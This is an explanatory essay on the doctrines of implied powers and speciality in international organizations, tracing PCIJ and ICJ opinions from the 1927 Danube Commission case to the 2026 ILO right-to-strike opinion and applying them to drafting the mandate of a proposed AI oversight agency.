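# Implied powers and the principle of speciality in international organizations, and the drafting of an AI agency's mandate

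## International organizations and where their powers come from

An international organization is a body that states create, usually by treaty, with its own organs and a legal existence distinct from its members. Examples include the United Nations (UN), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Labour Organization (ILO). The founding treaty may be called a constitution, statute or articles. Lawyers call any such treaty the constituent instrument or, more simply, the charter. An organization has only the powers that states have given it, most of which the charter states expressly. But charters are hard to amend and organizations last for decades, so sooner or later an organization wants to do something that its founders never wrote down. Lawyers judge such cases by two doctrines. The doctrine of implied powers holds that an organization may have a power its charter does not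 mention, while the principle of speciality requires it to stay within the purposes for which states created it.

### From treaty to organization

Governments adopted the WHO's charter in July 1946, and it came into force in April 1948. The charter is a treaty and is read under the ordinary rules for treaties, but it also created a new actor. In *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an opinion on the WHO's powers, the International Court of Justice said the object of such treaties is to create "new subjects of law endowed with a certain autonomy". A subject of law is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Sarooshi (2003) points out in *Some Preliminary Remarks on the Conferral by States of Powers* that a state does not confer powers on the new body by signing the charter alone, but only once it has ratified it.

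An organization acts through its organs. The WHO has a common arrangement: an assembly in which every member has a seat, a smaller executive board, and a permanent staff under a Director-General. Early organizations had much less. Klabbers, in *The Vacuum Assumption in International Organizations Law*, describes the Rhine Commission of 1815 as little more than an annual conference, at which one commissioner per state came to Mainz to make decisions. The telegraph union of 1865 began with no permanent body. Three years later its members added a small bureau to gather information on telegraphy, publish rates, collect statistics, carry out studies and produce a journal. Those tasks were the bureau's job, and nobody supposed that its skill in statistics allowed it to take up postal services or railways.

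A state, unlike an international organization, has what lawyers call general competence, so it needs no document to authorize it to legislate on fisheries, schools or computer chips. International law may forbid a particular act, but in the *Lotus* case of 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court, held that such restrictions on a state's independence cannot be presumed. By contrast, anyone who claims that an organization has a power must identify its source. Gadkowski (2024), in *Notes on the Attributed Powers of International Organizations*, adds that an organization has no power to create its own powers.

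### The vocabulary of powers

Under the rule of attributed powers, or conferral, an international organization has only the powers its members have conferred on it. Governments set up the European Commission of the Danube in 1856 to keep the mouths of the river open to shipping. Its mandate was for two years, and it continued after that only because governments extended the mandate at conferences in 1858, 1866 and 1871. States usually confer powers in an organization's charter, but they can do it elsewhere. Sarooshi gives the example of the peace treaty with Italy after the Second World War, under which the UN General Assembly was to decide the future of Italy's African colonies if the four main victors could not agree within a year. They could not agree, so the Assembly decided.

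An express power is written in the organization's charter. The WHO's charter, for example, lists the organization's functions in 22 subparagraphs, one of which allows it to propose conventions on international health matters. An implied power does not appear in the text, but courts hold that the members conferred it by necessary implication because it is essential to the organization's duties. The standard example is the UN's right to claim compensation for injuries to its staff, which the International Court recognized in 1949.

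Under the principle of speciality, an international organization, unlike a state, has no general competence, and the purposes for which states created it limit what it may do. The WHO may deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but the International Court held in 1996 that it may not consider whether their use is lawful. Speciality and attributed powers overlap so much that Gadkowski treats them as synonyms, relying on the French text of the 1996 opinion. Keeping both terms is still useful because attribution concerns where a power comes from, while speciality concerns how far the organization's field extends.

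An act is ultra vires when it exceeds the legal powers of the body that performed it. If the WHO fixed tariffs on steel, its decision would be ultra vires even if a majority had voted for it by the proper procedure. The International Court of Justice said in general terms in 1996 that a correct vote cannot make up for a lack of power.

### The Danube opinion of 1927

The opinion that lawyers most often cite for the origin of these rules concerned the Danube Commission, an unusual organization even for its time. *The Modernity of the 1927 PCIJ Advisory Opinion* (Miron, 2014) describes how the Commission levied charges, ran its own vessels and police, and had its own courts. Its regulations applied directly to anyone using the river, with criminal penalties for breaking them. By the 1920s its members were Britain, France, Italy and Romania, and it exercised these powers in Romanian territory.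 Romania accepted that the Commission could dredge and build, but denied that it could tax, police or judge.

The dispute centred on the stretch of river between the ports of Galatz and Braila. A treaty of 1883 had extended the Commission's authority up to Braila, but Romania never signed it, because the great powers had admitted its delegates to the conference only as consultants. After the First World War, a new charter for the river, the Definitive Statute of 1921, preserved the pre-war position without defining it. Then two ships collided in the port of Galatz, the Commission's inspector of navigation exercised police and judicial powers over the incident, and Romania objected. After conciliation failed, the Council of the League of Nations asked the Permanent Court in December 1926 for an advisory opinion, a non-binding answer to a legal question.

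The Permanent Court of International Justice (1927) answered a year later, by nine votes to one, that the Commission had the same powers above Galatz as below it, up to and including the port of Braila. Miron stresses that much of the reasoning rests on Romania's consent. Romania had ratified the Definitive Statute, and before the war it had gone along with the Commission's activity on the disputed stretch.

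The Court then had to divide authority inside the two ports, where both the Commission and Romania had some. Romania wanted lines drawn across the river at the edges of each port, with everything between them under Romanian control. The judges found no treaty to support this. A League committee had also listed at least 36 of the Commission's own rulings on incidents in those ports or their anchorages, which weighed against Romania's proposal. So the Court divided authority by function instead of territory. It explained in one sentence that because the Commission was an "international institution with a special purpose" and not a state, it "only has the functions bestowed upon it" by the Statute, "but it has power to exercise these functions to their full extent", so long as the Statute does not restrict it.

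The first half of that sentence expresses attribution and speciality, so an organization does not have a function that its charter does not mention. The second half is the basis of implied powers. If the charter grants a function without mentioning limits, the organization may use it fully.

Miron reads the second half as the first hint of implied powers, and "hint" seems the right word. Taken alone, the words mean only that nobody should read a granted function narrowly, and a cautious government could accept that and still deny every unwritten power. The stronger evidence comes three pages later, where the Permanent Court of International Justice applies the test to the ports. The Court held that the Commission had jurisdiction over the movement of ships, including ships entering and leaving port. Romania had the power to regulate moored ships, loading and other port services. But the Commission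 also had a duty to secure free navigation and equal treatment for all flags, and a port authority could defeat that duty by favouring some flags over others. No provision gave the Commission a right to intervene in such cases, and nobody could show that it had ever done so. The Court still held that the right existed, as "a necessary corollary to the duties" of the Commission.

The Court inferred a power from a function. A function is a task, such as keeping navigation free, and a power is a legal means of carrying it out, such as overruling a harbour master. Klabbers has observed that the Court used "functions" loosely for both. The resulting power was modest. The Commission could supervise Romania's actions in the ports to protect navigation and equal treatment, but it could not take over running the quays.

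### Existence, power and binding force

People often confuse three questions about an organization: whether it exists in law, whether it has a given power, and whether its acts bind its members.

Lawyers discuss the first as legal personality. Klabbers calls it a threshold for acting internationally, and notes that charters have rarely granted it explicitly. The older unions served their members, and nobody expected them to deal with the outside world. Italy's highest court used the term differently in 1931, in a case about a dismissed employee of the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome. It took personality to mean that the institute was independent of its member states and that Italian judges should stay out of its staff disputes. The International Court settled on the modern sense in its 1949 opinion on the UN, but added that the UN was not a state and did not have a state's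 rights and duties. Personality therefore allows an organization to act internationally without determining which powers it has. For example, the WHO's legal personality does not establish whether it may inspect a laboratory.

The 1927 opinion is almost entirely about the second question. As Miron remarks, the judges took the Danube Commission's personality for granted.

Sarooshi warns that a state which confers a power on an international organization is not necessarily bound by how the organization uses it. That depends on the terms of the grant. River commissions differ in their power to bind states and shipping. The old Danube Commission could make rules that applied directly to shipping. The present one, which rests on a 1948 convention, supervises technical works and cannot take binding decisions. The Rhine Commission can take binding decisions, but only unanimously, and a state may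 opt out of them. A government worried about its sovereignty would care a great deal about these differences, so when it objects that an organization lacks a power, it sometimes means that it never agreed to be bound by the organization's decisions.

### A charter for artificial intelligence

Governments may soon have to settle these points for artificial intelligence (AI). On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged them to develop it within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists among its elements common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation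 and oversight of advanced models. A framework need not create an organization, but someone must carry out the oversight, and there are already proposals for agencies, some with full draft treaties. The news agency UNB reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has suggested UN oversight patterned on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which coordinates safety standards among national regulators. A charter that told such an agency only to "evaluate" advanced models would leave open whether it could demand access to a model that a company refused to hand over, and whether it could pass judgment on a military system. The first is a question about implied powers and the second about speciality, and the drafters can answer both in advance if they anticipate them.

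### The order of steps

A lawyer who has to judge a disputed power can work through it as follows, with the inspector at Galatz as the example.

1. Fix the exact act and the organ that wants to perform it. "May the Commission's inspector exercise police powers over a collision in this port?" is a question that the law can answer. "How strong is the Commission?" is not. Personality and binding force go to one side at this stage.
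2. Read the charter for an express power or an express restriction, taking the words in their context and in the light of the treaty's purpose, together with what the members have since done under it. A clear grant makes any argument about implication unnecessary.
3. If the charter is silent, ask whether the power is essential to a duty that the charter does impose. The Commission's right to supervise the ports passed this test because without it Romania could have undone the equal treatment of flags.
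4. Ask whether the act falls within the organization's field at all, or belongs to the members or to some other organization.
5. Find out who decides. The organ concerned judges its own competence first, and often nobody reviews its answer. When a court does get the question, it may disagree: in 1996 the International Court of Justice accepted that the World Health Assembly had been entitled to form a view of its own powers, and then reached the opposite one.

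## How to read an organization's charter

Many disputes about unwritten powers are really about what the written words cover. Suppose a charter allows an agency to inspect "facilities", and its inspectors want to enter a data centre. If a data centre is a facility, the agency already has an express power to enter it.

### The Vienna rules

The rules for reading any treaty are in Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governments adopted in 1969. Under Article 5, the Convention applies to charters, subject to any relevant rules of the organization. Courts also apply the rules in Articles 31 to 33 to the many charters that are older than the Convention, because they regard these articles as a record of customary law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. A few organizations have no founding treaty. *Considerations on Limits to Dynamic / Evolutive Interpretation*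 gives the example of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which states created by a resolution.

Under Article 31, an interpreter reads the treaty in good faith and gives its words their ordinary meaning, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context means the rest of the text, including the preamble and annexes, and any related agreements the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter also considers any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, their subsequent practice, and other rules of international law that apply between them. Subsequent practice is what the parties do under the treaty after concluding it, and it has full force under Article 31 only if it establishes that they agree on the meaning. Courts consider all these elements together, and none automatically overrides the others.

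Drafting history is secondary. Article 32 lets an interpreter consult the negotiating records (the *travaux préparatoires*) to confirm a meaning already reached. They can determine the meaning only if the Article 31 reading is ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. One reason for this caution is that states often join a treaty long after the negotiations, and what they accept is the text.

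### Treaties of a particular type

In its 1996 opinion on the WHO and nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice applied these rules to charters, but called charters "treaties of a particular type" because they create new subjects of law. The Court said four elements may deserve special attention in interpreting them: the nature of the organization, the objectives its founders gave it, what it needs to perform its functions effectively, and its own practice.

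The organization's objectives add little, since Article 31 already requires the interpreter to consider a treaty's object and purpose. The nature of the organization matters when a charter uses a general word such as "measures", which may reasonably mean more for a body with inspectors than for a bureau that publishes statistics. When the words allow two readings, effective performance is a reason to prefer the one under which the organization can do its work.

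The largest addition to Article 31 is the organization's own practice. Article 31 covers the practice of the parties, which are states. An organization's organs often decide by majority, so its practice may include decisions that some members opposed. The best-known example is the UN Security Council's treatment of abstentions. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members for substantive decisions, which sounds as if all five must vote in favour. But for decades the Council has not treated a permanent member's abstention as blocking a decision. When South Africa challenged a resolution on this ground, the International Court held in 1971 that the practice was valid, relying on UN members' general acceptance of it.

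The Court has never said how much weight each of the four elements carries, and they do not always favour the organization. In 1996, the Court ruled against the WHO.

### Farm workers and the word "industry"

In *Advisory Opinion No. 2* (1922), the Permanent Court of International Justice had to decide whether the ILO could deal with farm workers. The ILO's charter, then Part XIII of the Treaty of Versailles, did not mention agriculture. The organization's first conference had voted 42 to 14 in 1919 to take up agricultural labour at a later session. The 1921 agenda included working hours on farms, unemployment, the protection of women and children, and insurance against accident and old age.

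France at first objected only that the subject was untimely. In October 1921 it added that the ILO's competence was in doubt because the treaty did not specifically mention agricultural workers. The conference reaffirmed its competence by 74 votes to 20. The vote to keep working hours on the agenda fell short of two-thirds, so the conference dropped them, but it adopted three draft conventions and seven recommendations on other aspects of farm labour. France took its objection to the Council of the League of Nations, which put the question to the Court.

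Opponents of the ILO's competence argued that states had surrendered sovereign rights when they created the organization, and that interpretation should not enlarge that surrender. The judges conceded that this might have some force, but answered that the question in every case is what the treaty's terms actually mean. In effect, they declined to presume against the organization.

They then read Part XIII as a whole. Its preamble referred to "conditions of labour" without qualification and gave ten examples of what needed improvement, from the length of the working day to vocational education. It also explained that governments should act together because a country that adopts humane conditions may lose business to countries that do not. The Court thought this applied to agriculture at least to some extent. Agriculture was also the world's oldest and largest industry, employing more than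 half of the world's wage-earners. The judges found it hard to believe that states had set up a permanent labour organization and left all those people out by failing to name them.

The best argument on the other side came from the French text, which was as authentic as the English. Several articles of Part XIII use *industrie* and *industriel*, which ordinarily refer to manufacturing. The judges consulted the Littré and Oxford dictionaries and found that the words have a narrow and a broad sense in both languages, so they had to rely on context. The French adjective appeared in provisions on matters such as which governments should have seats on the Governing Body, but not in the preamble, where the treaty defined the ILO's field. The Court thought that opponents had made too much of its occasional use.

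Opponents also pointed out that some of the treaty's general principles, such as the eight-hour day, were poorly suited to farms. The Court replied that no country had to adopt any measure it did not want, and that the conference had to allow for special conditions. Every argument for excluding agriculture would also have excluded shipping and fishing, yet the ILO had devoted almost an entire session to seamen and nobody had questioned its competence to do so.

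The Court gave practice and drafting history only a supporting role. No party had questioned the ILO's competence over agriculture between June 1919 and October 1921, although the organization had dealt with the subject repeatedly. The Court said that this might have decided the question if the text had been ambiguous, but it found no ambiguity. Counsel for France objected to any use of the drafting records, partly because states that had taken no part in the drafting had since joined. The Court did not rule on that objection because nothing in the records changed its conclusion. Judges Weiss and Negulesco did not concur.

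The Permanent Court of International Justice issued *Advisory Opinion No. 3* (1922) on the same day, in response to a companion request. The Council had asked whether the ILO could also examine proposals for organizing and developing methods of agricultural production. The Court held that this was not in itself the ILO's business, although the ILO could consider effects on production when it dealt with labour. The phrase "conditions of labour" was wide enough to cover farm workers, but it did not give the ILO authority over farming methods.

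### The right to strike opinion of 2026

On 21 May 2026 the International Court of Justice held, by ten votes to four, that a 1948 ILO convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike, although the convention does not mention strikes (*Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, 2026). *‘Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards’* (Novitz and Hendy, 2026) reports that 158 countries have ratified the convention.

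The dispute arose between employers and workers, who both vote alongside governments in the ILO's organs. The ILO's Committee of Experts, whose 20 members review how states apply its conventions, suggested in 1959 that a ban on strikes might conflict with Convention No. 87. By 1992 it had concluded that the right of unions to organize their activities under Article 3 includes the right to strike. Employers' representatives had begun to contest this reading in 1989. In 2012 they refused to discuss cases that involved it, and the conference committee that examines breaches of ILO conventions examined none that year. The Governing Body referred the dispute to the Court in November 2023.

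#### Jurisdiction

The ILO is a specialized agency, which means that it has its own treaty and a defined field, and is linked to the UN by agreement. A specialized agency can obtain an advisory opinion only if the UN General Assembly has authorized it to ask, the question is legal, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. The WHO's request failed on the last condition in 1996.

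The ILO easily met this requirement. The judges looked first to its charter, then noted that the organization had been developing labour standards since 1919 and ranks Convention No. 87 among its ten fundamental conventions. They concluded that a question about the convention's meaning was "undoubtedly" within the ILO's activities. One participant still asked the Court to decline, arguing that an answer would in effect settle a dispute between employers and workers who had not consented to a ruling. The Court saw no compelling reason to refuse, because years of negotiation had failed and the ILO's charter provides for referring such questions to the Court. All fourteen judges agreed that the Court had jurisdiction and should answer.

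#### Silence

Employers' groups argued that no provision of the convention covered strikes in its ordinary meaning. The International Court of Justice answered that the absence of an express provision does not necessarily exclude a subject. An interpreter may infer exclusion only if the relevant provisions, their context and the treaty's purpose all support it. The Court's authorities for this included the 1922 opinion on agriculture.

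The positive argument rested on three articles of the convention. Workers may form organizations (Article 2), an organization is a body for "furthering and defending" its members' interests (Article 10), and organizations may organize their activities and formulate their programmes (Article 3). "Activities" ordinarily covers any action in pursuit of an objective, including a strike. Unions must respect the law of the land, and states may decide how far the convention's guarantees apply to the armed forces and police, but neither limit excludes strikes. The convention's purpose is to guarantee freedom of association as a means of improving working conditions, and the judges considered strikes one of the main tools workers use to that end.

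Reading "activities" to include strikes takes more inference than reading "labour" to include farm labour. A farm worker plainly does labour, but a right to organize activities might cover meetings and publications without protecting every form of pressure on an employer. Judge Tomka dissented on roughly this ground. Mishra (2026) reports in *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* that he thought the convention protects the formation, autonomy and internal administration of organizations, but not particular forms of collective economic action.

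#### Practice and objections

Supporters of the right to strike relied heavily on subsequent practice, but they lost on this point. The International Court of Justice found that a significant majority of the parties had accepted the reading of the ILO's supervisory bodies. But some had challenged it over the years, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland opposed it in the proceedings. Practice counts under Article 31 because it is evidence of what all the parties understand the treaty to mean, and it cannot be such evidence when some of them openly disagree. The supervisory bodies' statements could not establish agreement by themselves, because those bodies are not parties. Their views matter under this heading only if states respond to them in a way that establishes agreement.

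The judges still used the majority's practice to confirm a reading they had reached on other grounds. Article 32 allows a court to consider practice for this purpose, as a supplementary means of interpretation, even when it falls short of general agreement.

The Court also concluded that the two human rights covenants of 1966 helped to establish a common understanding among the parties to Convention No. 87. Both covenants refer to the Convention, and the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights expressly protects the right to strike. Only eight parties to the Convention are outside that covenant, seven are outside the covenant on civil and political rights, and four are outside both. The Court examined the position of those four (the Comoros, Cuba, Kiribati and Saint Lucia) and found no sign that any of them rejected the right to strike.

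This is in tension with the finding on practice, because the opposition of a few states was enough to prevent agreement under one paragraph of Article 31, yet the Court inferred a common understanding that included those states under the next. In the Court's defence, all four objectors had accepted the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and none had made a reservation that excluded the right to strike altogether. But a state can accept a right under one treaty without accepting that another treaty contains it. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the outcome but argues that the reasoning should have been more consistent with state consent. OnLabor's *The ICJ Upholds a Right to Strike Under Convention No. 87* is more favourable and describes the use of the covenants as a template for arguments about other ILO instruments whose official reading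 some states resist.

#### The drafting records

The drafting history was the employers' best evidence. In 1948 the International Labour Office, the ILO's secretariat, summarized governments' replies to a questionnaire and remarked that the proposed convention related only to freedom of association "and not to the right to strike". Some participants wanted the International Court of Justice to give these records extra weight. They argued that the ILO, where employers and workers negotiate together with governments, had its own rule requiring this, of the kind that Article 5 of the Vienna Convention preserves. The judges were not persuaded that such a rule existed. They called the records inconclusive, noting that the questionnaire had asked only about strikes by public officials and that very few governments had commented on strikes in general.

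Tomka thought the records left little doubt that the drafters never intended to include the right, and accused the majority of cherry-picking. Vice-President Sebutinde considered the text so clear that the records were unnecessary. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World, Unite… and Strike?* (2026), Julia Emtseva sees an advantage in the Court's open examination of the employers' evidence, but worries that it has given other courts a template for reaching a result from the text first and then declaring inconvenient records inconclusive.

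#### "Great weight"

The International Court of Justice said that it could ascribe "great weight" to the pronouncements of the ILO's supervisory bodies. The phrase comes from a 2010 judgment about the Human Rights Committee, which supervises the covenant on civil and political rights. The Court's reasons then were clarity, consistency and legal security, so that people with rights under a treaty and states with duties under it could rely on a stable reading. But the Court repeated that it was "in no way obliged" to adopt the supervisory bodies' interpretation, and in the ILO case it used their views only to confirm what it had already found in the text. How much they would count against a contrary reading of the text is therefore still unknown.

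Judge Bhandari voted with the majority but would have preferred "due weight", assessed case by case. He thought the ILO's bodies lack the judicial character of the human rights committees. Judge Tomka objected that a contested practice cannot become authoritative guidance.

Judges Abraham, Xue and Hmoud also dissented. Xue called the ruling an exercise in human rights advocacy, while Novitz and Hendy were surprised only that the vote was not unanimous. The majority decided that the convention protects the right, but did not decide the right's content, scope or conditions.

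### From a convention to a charter

The Court interpreted a convention drawn up within the ILO and did not rule on the ILO's own powers. The right to strike belongs to workers and their organizations, and recognizing it gives the ILO no new power over anyone. The first draft of the request included a question about powers, which was whether the Committee of Experts was competent to find a right to strike in the convention and to specify its limits. The Governing Body removed that question before it voted, and the judges refused to restore it.

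The reasoning about silence applies easily to charters because it came partly from a case about one. If a charter allows an agency to "evaluate" products and does not mention software, the omission alone does not exclude software.

Suppose an organization's committees have claimed a power for thirty years, and most members accepted the claim but a few protested. On the Court's approach to practice, this history would not establish that the members agree on what the charter means, though it may support a reading that the text already favours. A government that wants to preserve its objection should therefore state it openly and repeat it. An organization might reply, with some justification, that a charter is a special kind of treaty and that the organization's own practice counts separately. But when the International Court accepted the Security Council's practice on abstentions, it relied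 on UN members' general acceptance of that practice.

"Great weight" is harder to transfer to an organ's reading of its own charter, because the supervisory bodies were interpreting the duties of states. An organ that interprets its own powers has an interest in the answer, so a court has less reason to defer to it.

### Adaptation or amendment

In 1959 the Committee of Experts suspected that strike bans might breach Convention No. 87. By 1992 it had found that Article 3 covers strikes, although the text had not changed. Lawyers call this kind of interpretation evolutive or dynamic. It overlaps with purpose-driven (teleological) interpretation, which gives great weight to a treaty's aims. But an interpreter can read a treaty for its purpose on the day it enters into force, as the judges of 1922 nearly did, whereas evolutive interpretation responds to needs that arise later.

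The Institute of International Law, an association of international lawyers, examined how far the organs of UN bodies may go in interpreting their charters. Arsanjani (2019) reported on the question for the responsible commission in *Are there Limits to the Dynamic Interpretation of the Constitution and Statutes*. *Limits to Evolutive Interpretation of the Constituent Instruments of the Organizations* (2021), the resolution members adopted on 4 September 2021, defines evolutive interpretation as reading a charter to achieve "perceived needs" of the organization that are consistent with its object, purpose and functions. Organizations may use it to address current challenges and fill unforeseen gaps, even where the charter contains no relevant text.

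The case for allowing this is largely practical. Organs have to interpret their charters in their daily work, and as the Institute observed, some very important activities of international organizations exist only because organs read their charters in this way. Formally amending the WHO's charter, by contrast, requires a two-thirds vote in its assembly and then acceptance by two-thirds of its members, each under its own constitutional procedure. Another argument rests on consent, since states that set up a permanent body and describe its work in general terms presumably expect those terms to apply to things that do not yet exist.

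Critics answer that states consented to a text, often after a vote in parliament, and that the text includes an amendment procedure. If an organ can achieve by interpretation what would otherwise require an amendment, a minority loses the protection that the procedure gave it. Purpose alone is also a poor limit, because founders state purposes broadly. The WHO's objective is the highest possible level of health for all peoples, and wages, housing and war all affect health. An interpreter who asked only whether an act would serve that objective would seldom find an act outside the WHO's powers.

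The Institute tried to address these worries with limits, some stronger than others. An evolutive reading must be consistent with the charter and may not violate the most basic rules of international law, from which states cannot depart even by agreement. The weaker limits require organizations to "take account of" fundamental principles and pay "due regard" to the functions of other organizations. The definition itself also has a weakness, because the organ that wants a power will usually be the one that perceives the need for it.

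The last provision is probably the most useful. When the members generally agree on an interpretation, lawyers should presume it valid and within the organization's powers, unless the charter provides otherwise. This makes the members' consent relevant again and places the burden on whoever challenges the interpretation. The Institute of International Law did not specify how many objectors it takes to defeat "general agreement". In the strike case, a few clear objections were enough to prevent agreed practice under Article 31, but the Institute's presumption can be rebutted, so requiring less agreement for it would be defensible.

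On these standards, the ILO's work on agriculture was an easy case, because the words "conditions of labour" covered it and no party had questioned it for more than two years. The Committee of Experts' authority to interpret ILO conventions is more doubtful. Employers argued in 2013 that the ILO's charter gives that task to the International Court of Justice, and that members would have to amend the charter before a committee could do it. Workers' representatives disagreed, and in 2023 the Governing Body removed the question that might have settled the matter.

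## How to test a claim of implied power

When nothing in the charter covers an act, whoever wants to perform it has to argue that the members conferred the power without writing it down. The usual test comes from the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), an advisory opinion on whether the UN could claim compensation for harm to its agents. The test uses the strict-sounding words "necessary" and "essential", but the judges applied them rather generously, and lawyers have disagreed ever since about how strict they are.

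### The Reparation opinion

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, and other UN agents were harmed around that time. In December the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN can bring an international claim against a state responsible for an injury to a UN agent on duty, for (a) the damage to the UN itself and (b) the damage to the victim or the victim's heirs. It also asked how a claim for the victim, if allowed, would fit with the rights of the victim's own state.

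The judges started with legal personality, since a body without it could not bring an international claim. The Charter's wording did not settle the matter, so they looked at the organization its members had set up. The members had given the UN organs and special tasks, had promised it "every assistance" in its actions, and had agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The judges concluded that the UN had international personality because they thought it could not achieve its purposes otherwise.

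The judges said that an organization's rights depend on its purposes and functions, which its charter may state or imply and its practice may develop. Legal personality alone therefore did not determine which claims the UN could bring. The UN had 58 members at the time, and it could hardly do its work if each claim required all their foreign ministries to act jointly. The judges concluded that the members must have given it the capacity to bring claims when its functions made them necessary.

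The Court agreed unanimously that this was enough to let the UN claim for its own losses. Such losses might include compensation the UN had to pay to an agent's family, or the cost of replacing someone on a distant mission. If a member broke an obligation to the UN, the judges could not see how the UN would obtain reparation without a right to claim it.

Whether the UN could claim for the victim's own losses was a harder question. By tradition, only the victim's state could do so, under what lawyers call diplomatic protection. The Court found that this tradition did not prevent the UN from claiming, because the UN would be complaining about the breach of an obligation to itself. But it also refused to treat employment by the UN as a kind of nationality. It acknowledged that the Charter did not expressly give the UN this power. Its test for an unwritten power was whether the members had conferred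 it on the organization "by necessary implication, as being essential to the performance of its duties".

The judges relied on facts about the UN's work to show that it met the test. The UN had to send agents to disturbed parts of the world, where they faced unusual dangers. If an agent was harmed, his home state might have no legal ground for a claim, or might not want to bring one. An agent who depended on his own government for protection might also become less independent of it, although Article 100 of the Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. An agent had to know that the UN would protect him whether his country was powerful or weak, and a stateless agent needed that assurance even more. Members had also agreed to assist the UN, and the judges thought that it could not work effectively unless it could call on a state to remedy a breach.

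The Court concluded, by eleven votes to four, that the UN could claim for the victim's losses too. The UN may make such a claim only when a state has broken an obligation meant to protect agents in their duties, so a state's mistreatment of a foreigner who works for the UN is not enough by itself.

The answers were the same for states outside the UN, which mattered because Israel did not join until the following month. By ten votes to five, the Court left the UN and the victim's state to reconcile their claims by agreement. Neither claim has priority, and the defendant need not pay twice for the same damage. The UN may claim against the victim's own state, because its right to claim is based on the victim's work for the UN, not on the victim's nationality.

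### Hackworth's dissent

In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, the American judge agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses, but he based this on written provisions. The Charter gives the UN the legal capacity it needs for its functions, and a 1946 convention allows it to make contracts, own property and bring legal proceedings. He reasoned that a body with those rights must be able to assert claims on its own behalf, and called this "a proper application of the doctrine of implied powers".

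He would not go further. He argued that the UN has delegated and enumerated powers, and that we should presume states wrote down the powers they wished to confer, in the Charter or in a related agreement. He wrote that "powers not expressed cannot freely be implied." In his view, an implied power must flow from an express power and be necessary to its exercise. The majority had instead reasoned from the UN's duties, which are much broader than its express powers.

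Hackworth also thought nobody had shown that the UN needed this power. UN employees were still nationals of their own countries, which could claim for them in the usual way. The UN could protect its prestige by claiming for its own losses, including what it had paid the victim under a contract or an established policy. If it wanted to claim for the employees as well, states could agree to let it do so for their nationals, and then nobody could question its authority.

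On independence, he thought the majority had a low opinion of the loyalty of UN staff. He pointed out that the charters of the ILO, the WHO, the International Monetary Fund and several other bodies contain much the same rule as Article 100, and asked whether all of them could now bring diplomatic claims for their agents. He evidently thought they could not, but the majority's reasons apply to WHO doctors sent into a war zone about as well as they applied to Bernadotte.

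### The two tests on the same facts

Bernadotte was Swedish, and Sweden could have brought a claim for his family's losses. Under Hackworth's approach, the UN would have claimed for its own losses, including any compensation it had properly paid to the family, and the majority allowed that claim too. In a case like Bernadotte's, the judges disagreed only about the part of the family's loss that the UN had not compensated, and it is hard to see why the UN needed to recover that part itself to do its work.

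The majority's best answer is that agents must be certain of protection in advance. An agent who accepts a dangerous posting does not know whether his government will still be willing to help him in two years. This is a plausible claim about how people behave, but the Court supported it with little more than the General Assembly's unanimous view that agents needed protection. Hackworth had no better support for his confidence in the agents' loyalty.

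The majority's case is much stronger for victims who are stateless or were harmed by their own state. If a UN interpreter has no nationality, no state is entitled to bring a claim under the ordinary rules. If a country's police kill a UN driver who is one of its own citizens, the only state that could bring a claim is the one that did the harm. The customary method that Hackworth relied on is unavailable in both situations, and he did not discuss either. The UN could still compensate the family and recover the money as its own loss, but only if a contract or policy provided for payment.

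If the judges had applied the necessity test strictly, they might have let the UN bring claims only for agents whom no state was able or willing to protect. Instead, they looked at the UN's missions in general and gave it the same power for all agents.

Some governments recognized that the Court had gone beyond existing law. The United Nations' *Hundred and Eighty-Fourth Meeting* (1949) records the debate on the opinion in the General Assembly's legal committee. Poland and Mexico accepted the UN's right to claim for its own losses but rejected the rest. Poland's delegate said that claims for individuals belonged exclusively to states. Britain's delegate, Gerald Fitzmaurice, welcomed the opinion but agreed with the Soviet delegate that it had created new law. This did not alarm him, because courts constantly face situations that existing rules do not fully cover. He was also pleased that the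 Secretary-General intended to consult the victim's government before bringing a claim.

### The bakery case of 1926

The Court denied that its test was new, citing the Permanent Court of International Justice's *Competence of the International Labour Organization* (1926), which concerned the ILO's power to regulate the work of employers. The New Zealand Herald (1926) reported that the dispute arose from a 1925 convention against night work in bakeries. The ban covered owners who did their own baking as well as employees, and the ILO's employers' group objected that an organization for protecting workers could not regulate employers.

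There were practical reasons to include owners. If an owner could bake all night, inspectors would struggle to tell whether his employees were helping him, and bakeries that relied on hired staff would lose trade to those that did not. The Permanent Court ruled for the ILO. Its answer, which the labour minister read to the British Parliament in November 1926 (Hansard, 1926), was that the ILO could propose legislation which, in order to protect workers, "also regulates incidentally the same work when performed by the employer himself". The judges did not give the ILO authority over employers' work in general.

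Gadkowski (2016), in *The doctrine of implied powers of international organizations*, quotes the passage that the later Court relied on. The Permanent Court found there that the parties had intended to give the ILO a very broad power to co-operate with them in protecting workers. It was "not conceivable" that they meant to stop it from proposing measures essential to that end. Gadkowski notes that some lawyers doubt this is a true precedent, because the judges did not base any power on necessary implication alone.

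The 1926 opinion supports the view that some unwritten powers exist, but it does not seem to favour the 1949 majority over Hackworth's dissent. The ILO already had an express power to propose labour legislation, and the only question was whether a proposal could also cover bakery owners. Hackworth could have accepted the result on his own test, since the ban on night work for employees would have been hard to enforce if owners were exempt.

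### The staff tribunal of 1954

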